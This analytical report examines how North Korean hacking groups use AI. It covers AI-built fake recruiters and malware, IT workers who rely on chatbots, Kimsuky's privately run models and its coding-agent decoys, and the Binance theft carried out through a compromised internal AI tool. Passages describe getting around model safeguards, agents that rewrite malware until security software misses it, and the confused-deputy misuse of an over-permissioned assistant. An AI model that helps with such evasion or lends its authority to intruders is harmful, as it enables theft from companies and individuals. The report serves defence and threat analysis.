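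The regime seems to see AI's potential for hacking. CyberScoop reports that Research Center 227, the hacking laboratory that Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered, has 90 staff and works around the clock on AI tools for tasks such as writing phishing documents and exploiting software flaws. One motive is fear that sanctions could cut North Korea off from foreign technology.

### HexagonalRodent

*Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a group of fairly unskilled hackers who have done a lot with commercial AI tools. Marcus Hutchins, who became known for stopping the WannaCry outbreak, investigated the group for the security firm Expel, which named it HexagonalRodent. Despite the title, the group is probably not part of the Lazarus Group as the MSMT uses the term. Expel thinks it belongs to Famous Chollima, another firm's name for a mix of IT workers and hackers who steal cryptocurrency with malware.

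HexagonalRodent targets software developers who work with cryptocurrency. Its members, like TraderTraitor's, pose as recruiters and send a programming test that contains malware. The malware can run as soon as the developer opens the project folder in a popular code editor, and a second copy hidden in the code runs if the first doesn't. The malware then searches for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. TraderTraitor uses the first infected laptop to get into a company's systems, but Expel found no sign that HexagonalRodent had tried to do that.

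The group infected 2,726 developers' computers and collected details of 26,584 wallets. Expel learned this from a database that the hackers had misconfigured and left exposed. The wallets entered in it between January and March 2026 held up to $12 million, which is the amount at risk rather than the amount stolen. The database contained no private keys, so Expel couldn't tell which wallets the hackers could spend from. Many of the wallets also had a hardware device protecting them.

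Hutchins traced money from at least 13 of the wallets to an address that North Korea controls. The address has received over $1.1 million since 2023, perhaps not all of it from this group. Expel's evidence doesn't prove the claim in WIRED's headline, *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions* (Greenberg and Burgess, 2026), though the claim may well be right.

The database contained 31 campaign numbers divided among six teams, which would mean 31 hackers if each had one number. On the web page that displayed the data, team leaders could see what each member had brought in, and an administrator could see this for everyone, but the page had no way to move coins. Hutchins concludes that the page was for monitoring staff.

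If there were 31 hackers, they could have matched the IT workers' usual quota of $10,000 a month each by stealing about 8 percent of the $12 million in the wallets, or $930,000 over the three months.

### What AI did for the group

WIRED reports that the group used AI in virtually every part of the operation. It built websites for its fake companies with an AI design tool and invented leadership teams, many with AI-generated portraits. Expel also found two new hacking tools written entirely with AI, which Expel could be sure of because the hackers had accidentally leaked some of their prompts.

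The group also asked AI models to inspect its own programming tests for malware, probably to learn how to hide the malware better. Some of the developers it targeted had been running the same check. The models often found the malware easily, which led several developers to expose the fake recruiters publicly.

AI's role in writing the main malware is less certain. The two main programs, BeaverTail and OtterCookie, had been around for some time, and their code is too scrambled to show who or what wrote it. Only the small program that loaded them had the long, formal comments and emojis typical of AI-written code. OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT, mostly for questions that could have had a legitimate purpose, and that its models refused or redirected the more obviously malicious requests. But OpenAI can see only its own service, and the hackers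 also used the coding tool Cursor, which blocked them.

Hutchins argues that AI lets these hackers do things they otherwise couldn't, such as setting up the servers for an attack. This is plausible for the servers and the websites, but it is less plausible that the whole operation depended on AI. The MSMT says North Korean hackers had been running a similar campaign, with fake job interviews and BeaverTail, since at least December 2022. AI coding tools were much weaker then. AI probably made an existing method easier to carry out, and opened it to people who couldn't have managed it before.

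Hutchins had expected AI to be little help in writing malware that escapes detection. A language model tends to reproduce what is common in its training data, and the best-documented tricks are also the ones that security software detects best. HexagonalRodent's AI-written malware was indeed neither new nor especially evasive. It worked anyway, because most of the victims were using personal computers with little or no protection.

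The malware got past leading security products on a few company computers, which surprised Expel. Hutchins puts this down to luck. The hackers wrote it in two languages that are unusual for malware but common in everyday development, so it looked like ordinary work. The products raised alerts only after their makers had learned the addresses of the hackers' servers. An expert might have chosen those languages deliberately and could try something else if that stopped working, but these hackers may not know why they succeeded.

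### IT workers who can't do the job alone

IT workers use the same tools to get jobs and keep them. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes North Koreans who had technical jobs but appeared unable to do basic programming or write a professional message without AI. About 61 percent of their activity involved the visible parts of websites and apps, and 26 percent was other programming. In a summary of the findings, Anthropic (2025) says the workers used to need years of training, which was a major bottleneck for the regime, and that AI has eliminated this bottleneck.

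That conclusion is too strong. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, but not what they could do without it, and plenty of competent programmers now hand their simplest tasks to AI. Anthropic also sees only the workers who use Claude. Training was also never the scheme's only bottleneck, because the workers need facilitators too.

Some of the workers could probably manage without AI at one time. Clifford and colleagues found that IT workers switched their internal messages from Korean to English around October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They may have used translation software, but the regime evidently expected them to cope in English. The workers Anthropic saw could be newer recruits with less training, or trained people who have stopped doing the work themselves.

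Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how North Koreans use AI at each stage of a job. Workers Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet ask chatbots for lists of names from a particular country and for summaries of the skills that job advertisements require. They use a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they use AI to help answer colleagues' technical questions and keep the tone of their messages consistent.

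A related group, Coral Sleet, has gone further by using AI agents throughout the preparation of its attacks, from building fake company websites to setting up servers and testing malware. It also got around a model's safeguards to produce malicious code. Some of that code was OtterCookie, so Coral Sleet and HexagonalRodent may overlap, though several North Korean groups use versions of the same malware.

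Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" and says people still choose the goals and the targets. As of March 2026, it had seen attackers experimenting with agents but not using them at scale. Coral Sleet was therefore an early case, by North Korean standards, of what this report calls adopting autonomous agents.

### Does AI multiply the workforce?

If AI lets one person do the work of three, a program with 3,000 workers may in effect gain roughly 6,000 more for routine programming. That increase is a poor guide to how much more North Korea could steal, because most of the stolen money comes from a handful of thefts. Four of TraderTraitor's 14 thefts account for 81 percent of the MSMT's total. Equaling the Bybit theft would take about 120 campaigns like HexagonalRodent's if the hackers emptied every exposed wallet, and about 1,200 if they took a tenth of the value.

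The table compares several illustrative scenarios, not forecasts, of how AI might add to the $2.84 billion that North Korea stole in those 21 months.

| What AI makes possible | Extra money stolen | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Every group except TraderTraitor steals twice as much | $255 million | 9% |
| Ten new groups expose as much as HexagonalRodent every three months and steal a tenth of it | $84 million | 3% |
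| The same ten groups steal all of it | $840 million | 30% |
| TraderTraitor carries out one more theft of its median size | $40 million | 1% |
| TraderTraitor carries out one more theft the size of Bybit | $1.46 billion | 51% |

AI would therefore make the most difference if it relieved the shortage of top hackers, which it could do without matching their skill. Suppose an expert spends four days a week on reading, writing messages and routine programming, and one day on work that only an expert can do. If AI takes over the four days of routine work, the expert can work on five times as many thefts. Much of the work in the Bybit theft was routine in this way. The MSMT says that TraderTraitor's hackers have obtained accounts for ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

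AI could also give a second group, CryptoCore, the expertise it lacks to match TraderTraitor, and the regime would then have two units capable of very large thefts. CryptoCore uses similar tricks to get into cryptocurrency companies but is somewhat less sophisticated, and its largest theft on the MSMT's list was worth $36 million.

Evidence from other countries' hackers suggests that this is becoming realistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that AI has largely closed the gap in labor and tools between state hackers and individuals. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole. These were the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so they aren't typical. But the method a Chinese espionage group used with Claude in 2025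 had since spread to criminals and lone individuals.

In one of these attacks, which resembles the middle of the Bybit theft, criminals used one stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours. The Bybit thieves spent about 12 days studying Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account, but their task was harder because they also had to work out how to deceive Bybit's signers without alerting other customers. Even so, turning a developer's stolen access into control of a cloud account no longer seems to require a rare expert.

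Hackers linked to Russian intelligence have also automated the skilled job of getting malware past security software. When a security product detected their malware, their AI agents rewrote and retested it until the product no longer did. HexagonalRodent got past security software by luck, and a system like this would let a group with no more skill do so repeatedly. Experts would still have to build the system, but one team could build it for many less skilled groups. Research Center 227 would be an obvious place to do that, though there is no public evidence that it has.

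AI companies can slow this down. According to Hutchins, Anthropic banned several North Korean groups before they had sent Claude any prompts. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the attacks it describes relied on weaker ones. But a ban can't stop hackers from using a model they run themselves. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that the espionage group Kimsuky does this.

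More capable hackers wouldn't necessarily lead to many more thefts as large as the one from Bybit. Few companies hold more than a billion dollars in cryptocurrency, and those that do can use AI to look for weaknesses too. North Korea would also have to launder what it stole. The most likely result, though this is an inference, is a large increase in thefts of a few million dollars and a smaller increase in very large ones. The additional very large thefts could still bring in most of the extra money.

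### If companies stop hiring remote programmers

AI helps IT workers keep their jobs, but it could also eliminate those jobs. Suppose a shop pays a freelancer $3,000 for a website that an AI agent builds for $30. The freelancer keeps most of the fee until the shop's owner finds out about the agent. According to Anthropic's figures, the North Korean workers mostly asked Claude for web and app design, which their clients could ask it for just as easily.

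Hutchins thinks four years of layoffs in the technology industry have probably hurt the IT-worker scheme badly and forced North Korea to move people into other ways of making money. HexagonalRodent may have started as a team of IT workers. Hutchins offers no figures for the effect of the layoffs, which also had causes besides AI. The MSMT estimates that the workers earned slightly less in 2024 than in 2023, which is consistent with a weaker market, but China was also sending some of them home in 2024.

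A weak job market helps North Korea in other ways. Developers who have sent hundreds of applications without an answer are less likely to be suspicious when a recruiter writes. Layoffs also leave more people in financial trouble, which makes them easier to recruit as facilitators.

If companies hire fewer remote programmers, North Korea will lose both wages and the inside access that its workers use for blackmail and theft. A company that replaces its freelancers with an AI agent ends that access, although hackers might then try to take over the agent.

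North Korea would find it hard to replace the wages with small thefts. If the scheme lost half of its 2024 income, the regime would lose at least $175 million a year. A group that stole a tenth of what HexagonalRodent exposed would bring in about $4.8 million a year, so replacing the lost income would take 36 such groups. With about 31 people each, the groups would need some 1,100 hackers, whom the regime could find among its IT workers. But if each group had to infect as many computers as HexagonalRodent did, together they would need nearly 100,000 new victims every three months, and there are probably not that many cryptocurrency developers in the world.

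## Kimsuky's AI models run on its own servers

When a hacker uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company behind it can review the conversation, close the account and publish what it learned. If the hacker runs a model privately, the model's developer can do none of this. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, the espionage group in the Reconnaissance General Bureau's 63 Research Center, had set up software for running language models on its own machines. A month later, Genians found signs that the group had also used an AI agent to write documents for its attacks.

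The August findings are stronger evidence that Kimsuky was preparing to use private models than that it already relied on them, because the questions Genians could trace to a chatbot went to ChatGPT.

### What Genians found

Genians spent months studying servers that Kimsuky used to control infected computers, develop malware, manage stolen data and study AI. The logs contain some of the hackers' own keystrokes and clipboard contents, probably because they were testing their spying tools on themselves.

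Ollama, GPT4All and Msty are programs for running *open-weight models*, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can use them privately. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* mistakenly calls the programs themselves models. Someone could use Ollama to download Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, then ask the model questions without an internet connection.

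| Software | What it does | What Genians found | What that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs language models on the user's own machine | Key files that the program creates when it first starts | Someone ran it |
| GPT4All | Runs models and lets them search the user's documents | A document database | Someone set it up for use |
| Cursor | Helps programmers write code with AI | Records of hackers working on files in it | Hackers used it |
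| Msty | Manages private and online models in one place | An installer and installed files | Someone installed it |
| LangChain, Semantic Kernel and similar libraries | Provide ready-made code for building agents | Packages in a folder meant for pictures | Someone collected them |
| Whisper | Turns recorded speech into text | Two compressed files and a saved tutorial | Someone collected it |

Ollama's key files show that someone started the program, but not that it did any useful work. GPT4All's document database reveals more, because it belongs to a feature that searches a collection of files for passages relevant to a question and has the model answer from them. A spy with 10,000 stolen emails could ask which ones mention a foreign minister's next trip and get an answer without opening them. But the existence of the database doesn't show which files it covered. They could have been stolen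 documents or the programming guides that the hackers were studying.

Genians infers three uses from the collection as a whole: finding valuable information in stolen files, transcribing stolen recordings, and building AI into the group's own tools. The third is plausible because the libraries are for C#, a programming language the group already uses. But Genians hasn't shown the group doing any of the three with stolen material.

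The closest thing to it was a request that one hacker typed in Korean and put through Google Translate. The hacker asked whether "here" contained any exposed wallet details, Gmail passwords or other personal information, and for a careful analysis. The request reads like an instruction to an AI model, but Genians found no record of anyone submitting it to one. The newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 goes too far in *THE OFFLINE TURN* by treating it as part of the proof that Kimsuky already sorts its stolen data this way. The logs do show a hacker asking ChatGPT how to disable reporting in Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows.

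Genians places the group at a stage of "research and knowledge acquisition". Its main evidence is a folder of saved Korean web pages, including a beginner's guide to machine learning in C# and a tutorial on extracting text from audio files. It found neither the large datasets needed to train a model nor the files that training would produce. In 2024, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, an official of South Korea's National Intelligence Service saw signs that North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI, but Genians found no trace of such work here.

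All of this evidence comes from one firm, and The Next Web cautions that the findings could not be independently verified. The case for North Korean involvement rests on several clues that would each be weak alone. The hackers used North Korean spellings and kept them even after correcting their typing. The logs listed one computer's manufacturer as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets. The attacks also reused techniques from earlier Kimsuky campaigns.

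### Decoys from a coding agent

Kimsuky often emails its victims files disguised as documents. Opening one starts the malware and usually displays a harmless *decoy* document to make the victim less suspicious. In July 2025 the group used AI-generated deepfake images in such an attack on a South Korean military-related organization, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025). In 2026 it began regularly using decoys that appeared to be AI-written.

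Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (2026) identifies the tool used to make some of Kimsuky's newer decoy documents. The firm examined 13 malicious files from August 2026 and 29 decoys from the accounts that supplied them. Eleven of the decoys were distinct documents, and the rest were copies under other names. Four of the 11 listed opencode, an open-source coding agent, as the program that created them. A coding agent can produce a document by writing and running a program that generates it.

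The four documents imitated business notices about insurance premiums, interest payments, government-backed loans and store records. Nobody seems to have checked them carefully. One advertised loans of up to 100 million won at 2 percent interest but still contained a note marking the figures as placeholders. Such notes appeared as many as nine times in the documents Kimsuky sent.

All four documents also have the same creation time, exactly noon in Korea on August 16. Genians takes this as a sign that a single automated process made them together. The agent could instead have filled in such a round time itself, but that would also suggest that software rather than a person made the documents.

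Another four decoys came from a different process, in which a browser running without a visible window converted web pages into PDFs. It produced all four within about 18 minutes. These were more polished and had no leftover placeholders. Genians thinks AI probably wrote them too, but an ordinary script filling in a template could also have produced them.

This was the first time Genians had detected Kimsuky using a coding agent in its attacks, according to The Korea Times' *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (2026). The name in the files, opencode, doesn't identify the model that wrote the decoys, because opencode can work with a commercial or a private model. The decoys therefore don't prove that Kimsuky's private models have produced anything.

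### What outsiders can no longer see

Much of what the public knows about North Korea's use of AI comes from the companies whose services its hackers used. cyberwarrior76 traces this to February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI reported that Kimsuky had used language models to research software flaws and draft deceptive emails to Korea specialists. Anthropic could work out how much of the IT workers' activity involved web design, but only because their requests passed through its systems.

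Suppose a Kimsuky hacker uploads a stolen embassy report to a commercial chatbot and asks for a summary. The company now has a copy of the report. If it notices, it can close the account, warn the embassy and tell other companies what to look for. If the hacker uses a model on a private machine instead, no AI company receives the report. The model's maker may not know the machine exists, and can't take back a downloaded model.

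Running a model privately doesn't remove every safeguard. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, and downloaded copies keep that training. Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had retrained a model to remove these refusals, but the group could download a version that someone else has altered this way.

Outsiders can still observe what reaches the victim. The malware has to run on the victim's computer and communicate with a server, and the decoys may contain traces such as the name of the agent that made them. Researchers can also learn a lot when hackers are careless, as Kimsuky was with its logs. But when hackers run their own models, researchers lose a regular source of information about what they are trying to learn and build before an attack. As more groups do this, a lack of reports about North Korean agents will become weaker evidence that there are none.

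### What privacy costs the hackers

A private model is usually weaker than the best commercial ones, because the companies that make those don't publish the parameters. It also needs hardware, and how much depends mainly on its size. If each parameter takes up four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can provide. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, or at least seven data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each. Both need some extra memory while running. Kimsuky's hackers had collected software for running models on Nvidia graphics chips, so they probably had such chips or expected to get them.

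Agents need more computing power because they may call on a model hundreds of times to finish one job. According to *북한 해커도 AI로 무장…"연말 AI 에이전트 공격 가시화"* (김, 2026), the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute expected AI agent attacks by state-backed hackers, including North Korea's, to become visible by the end of 2026. The institute's head added that searching for software flaws takes a huge amount of processing, so the attacks would depend largely on whether the hackers had enough computing power.

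The group also has to choose a model, connect it to its other software and fix it when it breaks, work that a commercial provider would do for its customers. The saved tutorials suggest that Kimsuky's hackers were still teaching themselves how to do this.

These drawbacks matter less for some jobs. A modest model can summarize a stolen email, and an espionage group has good reason to keep that email away from an American company. An IT worker building a client's website has less to hide in each request and gains more from the best model available. Espionage groups may move to private models first, while IT workers keep using commercial accounts for as long as they can get them. This is an inference from the nature of the work, but Kimsuky's use of ChatGPT suggests that even a single group may divide its work between private and commercial models.

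### Foreign models and Research Center 227

Private models make North Korea less dependent on foreign companies. TraderTraitor can use its ChatGPT and DeepSeek accounts only until the companies close them. A downloaded model would keep working, but North Korea would still rely on companies in the United States, Europe and China to publish better ones. If they stopped, its hackers would have to find another source or use models that gradually became outdated.

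One possible source is theft. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes IT workers who seek jobs at companies developing AI, where they can learn about the technology and steal it. In one case, a worker interviewed with an AI-focused organization and drew interest from about 20 other companies on the same day, all for AI development jobs. If North Korea took an agent's code from such an employer and ran it in Pyongyang, that would be copying, but there is no known case of this. 38 North says North Korea generally prefers the easiest route, such as reusing open-source projects with few changes. At present, that probably means downloading what others have published.

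Research Center 227 could eventually provide its own tools. Much of what is known about the center comes from one unnamed source inside North Korea. The source told Daily NK that work to set it up began on March 9, 2025, in Pyongyang's Mangyongdae district, away from the Bureau's headquarters. The Bureau planned to recruit the center's first researchers from leading universities and doctoral programs.

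According to the source, the staff's tasks include defeating security systems, developing AI-based ways to steal information, hacking financial assets and building programs that collect and analyze information automatically. They develop these programs in North Korea and are meant to respond quickly to information from hackers abroad.

No public evidence connects the center to Kimsuky's servers or to any particular attack, though the center and Kimsuky both belong to the Bureau and the automatic analysis resembles what Genians thinks Kimsuky is working toward. The tutorials are slight evidence against a close connection, because hackers who received finished AI tools from a central laboratory would need beginners' guides less. The center may have been serving other groups, or it may not have had much to offer yet.

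On October 29, 2026, South Korea's intelligence service said that North Korea had also created a body to oversee the development of AI for defense (송, 2026, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*). This body seems more likely to cover weapons and command systems than cryptocurrency theft.

### How far Kimsuky has adopted agents

By August 2026, Kimsuky had almost certainly adopted an autonomous agent in a narrow sense. The hackers controlled opencode, which uses software tools to work through a task in several steps, but they are known to have used it for only one small part of an attack. Genians found no sign that an agent chose the victims, sent the emails or decided what to steal. The malware automatically fetched new instructions at fixed intervals, but it was not an agent because it didn't work out for itself what to do next.

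By March 2026, Coral Sleet had gone further and was using agents throughout its preparations. There is no public evidence that either group has let an agent run an attack from start to finish.

The libraries suggest that Kimsuky wants to do more than write decoys, because they would let one of its C# programs get its next step from a model and carry it out. Such a program could read a newly stolen mailbox, pick out the contacts most worth attacking and draft an email to each in the victim's style, leaving a hacker only to approve the messages. This is an inference about what the parts could do together, but they are publicly available and the hackers had already collected most of them. If the model ran on Kimsuky's own servers, outsiders might see no sign of the attack until the emails arrived.

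## The Binance theft of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It is the largest known cryptocurrency theft. Binance's own figure of $6.34 billion is a little over four times what TraderTraitor took from Bybit and more than twice the $2.84 billion that the MSMT says North Korea stole in the 21 months to September 2025.

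On their way to the wallets, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get from one engineer's computer into two others. Kimsuky and HexagonalRodent, by contrast, had signed up for their AI tools or downloaded them.

### Three engineers

In its *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance suspected a single compromised laptop. On November 3 it published a longer report on a campaign that had begun in June and involved three engineers. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes that report at length and, like Binance, calls the engineers A, B and C.

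Engineer A deployed the wallet team's software. In June, A searched for Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software, and clicked an advertisement for a tampered copy. The advertisement appeared above the real program in the search results, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline gives the loss in Singapore dollars. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed A's credentials. But the hackers had already learned what A and others on the wallet team did.

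Engineer B was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director saw from B's profile that B worked at Binance and made contact through a genuine job-hunting platform. A supposed human resources officer held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Someone posing as the chief executive of a company that didn't exist held the second. Near the end, B had to download an assignment, which contained malware, onto a work computer. TraderTraitor had used the same kind of lure before the DMM Bitcoin theft, though apparently with fewer impersonators.

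B's security software missed the malware, so the hackers had access to the computer for at least 20 days before their next known move. On October 20 they used B's computer and the AI tool to take control of the computers of A and Engineer C, another wallet developer. A's computer held a digital pass for starting new programs in Binance's systems. On October 29 the hackers logged on to C's computer, used credentials stolen from A, and launched the program that carried out the theft.

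Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, or more than one a week.

### Four hours of transfers

The first coins left Binance at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, the hackers had moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency used mainly for payments, from five online wallets to an address they controlled. They emptied online wallets on ten blockchains, most of them in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

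Binance found no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), the hackers had reached a service that authorizes wallet transactions. They could submit withdrawals to that service, so they probably didn't need a key.

An internal alert about large transfers prompted Binance to investigate and suspend withdrawals, but the last unauthorized transfer came at 23:56, almost four hours after the first. AsiaOne reports that the hackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke their permissions. The suspension presumably blocked customer withdrawals but left the hackers' permissions valid until someone revoked them.

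| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | $1.46 billion | $6.34 billion |
| Time from first known infection to theft | 17 days | About five months |
| Whose computers the hackers used | A developer's at an outside supplier | Engineers' at the exchange itself |
| What they emptied | One cold wallet | Hot wallets on ten blockchains |
| How they got the transfers authorized | By deceiving three human signers | By reaching the service that authorizes transactions |
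| Share frozen early on | About 3 percent after a month | About 45 percent after five days |

Binance evidently kept billions of dollars in hot wallets, although exchanges normally keep most of their coins offline. The hackers also seem to have been able to choose when to steal the coins, whereas at Bybit they had to wait for the exchange to top up a wallet.

This account comes almost entirely from Binance, which has an interest in describing the attack as hard to stop. The details could also change, because the investigation was still under way when the company published its report, and Richard Teng, one of its two chief executives, said the hackers' software had destroyed itself and its traces as it went.

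### Who did it, and who laundered the money

The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor for the theft, and Binance also attributes it to North Korea. The fake recruiter fits TraderTraitor's record, but CryptoCore and HexagonalRodent use the same lure, so it isn't enough to identify the group. Greig reports that the FBI also blames TraderTraitor for stealing nearly $300 million from the cryptocurrency company KelpDAO in April 2026.

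The laundering began at once and was largely automatic. Within about four days, Elliptic had counted some 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Filling 12,000 wallets at that pace takes about three and a half days without a break, so the hackers or their helpers must have kept the transfers going almost continuously.

That speed doesn't require an AI agent. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, described procedures that start the next phase of laundering whenever a wallet receives money. A simple script can do this, but an agent would be more useful when something unexpected happens, such as a service refusing a deposit.

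It's also unclear whose automation it was. Vaughn attributes it to TraderTraitor. But Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, says TraderTraitor hands its stolen coins to Chinese launderers unusually quickly, for a lump sum or a percentage, so the launderers may have been the ones moving the money. If they were, the scripts are weak evidence of how well North Korea itself can automate.

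By November 20, Elliptic had counted more than 27,000 wallets and 90,000 transactions across at least 16 blockchains, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The launderers had slowed to an average of about one new wallet every 105 seconds. Activity then picked up again, and between November 17 and 20 they emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets linked to the theft, moving 488,000 ether worth $860 million. They sent most of it to new addresses in batches of 12,000 ether and converted only about $70 million into bitcoin.

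They also passed 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, through *coinjoins*, transactions that combine several people's payments so that outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom. Elliptic had seen few signs that anyone had converted the stolen funds to cash.

The 18,270 bitcoin that the hackers took directly from Binance hadn't moved. They were worth about $1.41 billion at the November 3 price, but only about $1.18 billion at the price implied by Elliptic's coinjoin figures. Whoever held them had lost over $230 million on paper by waiting.

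### Frozen, returned and replaced

By November 3, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. They did much better than after the Bybit theft, mainly because much of the money was in dollar stablecoins, whose issuers can freeze them, while Bybit lost mostly ether, which has no issuer. Tether froze $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main wave of transfers, and Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later. The two freezes made up nearly two-thirds of the $2.85 billion.

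On November 20, addresses linked to the theft still held another $2.35 billion, mostly in ether and bitcoin. At $6 million a day, roughly the minimum pace implied by the MSMT's account of the Bybit laundering, brokers would need more than a year to cash that out.

Several platforms said they were decentralized and couldn't block the addresses on the FBI's list. On November 18, Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi. The court also allowed it to notify the holders of some 26,000 addresses over the blockchain. The order may influence exchanges and brokers that obey courts, but it can't move coins out of a private wallet.

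Very little of the money has come back. Binance received the first confirmed return on December 2, about $27.8 million in the stablecoin USD1, which was less than half a percent of its loss. BitGo, which issues the coin for a cryptocurrency venture backed by President Trump's family, moved the tokens out of a frozen wallet without the holder's consent, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). The security council of Arbitrum, another blockchain network, had moved about $32 million to a protected wallet, but the network's governing body would still have to approve returning it to Binance.

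Binance promised to cover every loss and paused withdrawals for almost two days, then began reopening them on November 1. The company said it had replaced all the stolen assets by November 13, using its own money and two insurance funds. Cabral (2026), in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*, reported on November 27 that a withdrawal freeze had ended, presumably a restriction left over from October. BitGo's transfer was still five days away, so the "recovery" in that headline can't mean the return of the stolen coins.

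Replacing customers' funds shifts the loss to Binance's owners but doesn't reduce North Korea's gain. It also keeps the exchange open, so it remains a worthwhile target for another theft.

### What the internal AI tool did

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques and said they reached it through Engineer B's computer. Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne reports which model the tooling used, what systems it could access or how it helped the hackers take over the other two computers.

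The hackers' only reported use of the tool was on October 20, against the two engineers' computers. They reached the exchange's wallets nine days later with stolen credentials. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, overstates the tool's role by writing that the hackers used it to take control of the wallets.

The tool probably had some authority beyond B's computer, though this is an inference. If it could do only what B could already do, the hackers would have gained little from it except perhaps information about colleagues and their machines. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that those controls were part of the problem, but a careful company might rebuild any tool that intruders had accessed.

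An intruder can use an AI assistant with broad permissions to reach systems that a compromised employee can't open. In a hypothetical company with 100 computer systems, each engineer can open five, so an intruder who takes over one engineer's laptop can reach five. The company then gives everyone an assistant that finds and fixes faults in all 100 systems, using a single account of its own. If the assistant carries out any employee's request, the same intruder may now be able to reach all 100. Security specialists call a program misused in this way a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

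An assistant that already has information about how a company's systems fit together could also answer many of an intruder's questions in minutes, whereas the Bybit hackers spent days on this kind of study. The company's security staff might not notice, because the questions come from a real employee's account and new engineers ask similar ones.

One remedy is to let the assistant do only what the person asking could do. That would limit the intruder in the example to five systems, but it would also make the assistant less useful, because an engineer who asks why withdrawals are slow may need information from several other teams' systems. A company could instead let the assistant read other teams' systems but require a second person to approve any change it makes to someone else's computer.

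### Was the victim's AI the only new thing?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the theft was novel because of the victim's AI, not the attackers'. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a tampered installation program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. People have asked since 2023 what hackers could do with AI, but few have asked what they could do with their victims' AI. According to Segal, this is the first large incident to raise that question in public.

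Teng probably describes the same event as Segal, but in vaguer words. In Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), Teng says the attackers combined fake interviews, disguised malware, compromised devices and "AI techniques". The last phrase could mean that the attackers brought their own AI, but Binance's written report has a very similar list, in which the only AI item is the compromised internal tool.

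A better objection is that the hackers may have used AI even if, as Segal shows, they could have managed without it. TraderTraitor has had chatbot accounts, and the fake company that interviewed Engineer B could have been built with AI, as HexagonalRodent's fake companies were. AI could also have helped to write the messages, research the wallet team or hide the malware. Constantin notes security experts' warnings that such groups may be using AI in their thefts. No published evidence shows that the hackers used AI in this theft, but such evidence would be hard to find, especially after their software destroyed itself.

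Segal's claim about need is still convincing, because TraderTraitor robbed DMM Bitcoin and Bybit with a similar mix of deception and stolen access, and investigators of those thefts reported no use of AI. If AI contributed to the Binance theft, it more likely saved the hackers time than gave them an ability they lacked.

"Only novelty" is harder to defend, because Binance's list also includes an "advanced transaction-authorisation method" that Segal's leaves out. That method may have kept the transfers going for hours after Binance suspended withdrawals, which directly affected how much the hackers took. The method could be new even if no AI was involved.

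The AI tool may not have been decisive either. Hackers spread between office computers long before companies had AI assistants. TraderTraitor might have found another way from B's computer to the wallet team, though it would have needed more time and might have been easier to detect. The tool is the newest part of the theft and the most relevant to autonomous agents, but the public evidence doesn't show that the theft would have failed without it.

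If most of the attack used familiar methods, existing precautions could have stopped it before the hackers reached the tool. Segal recommends running a recruiter's code only on a disposable *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that the user can delete. This might have protected Engineer B, but Engineer A's infection in June came from an advertisement, not a coding test, so Segal's claim that the precaution "removes the entire attack" is too strong.

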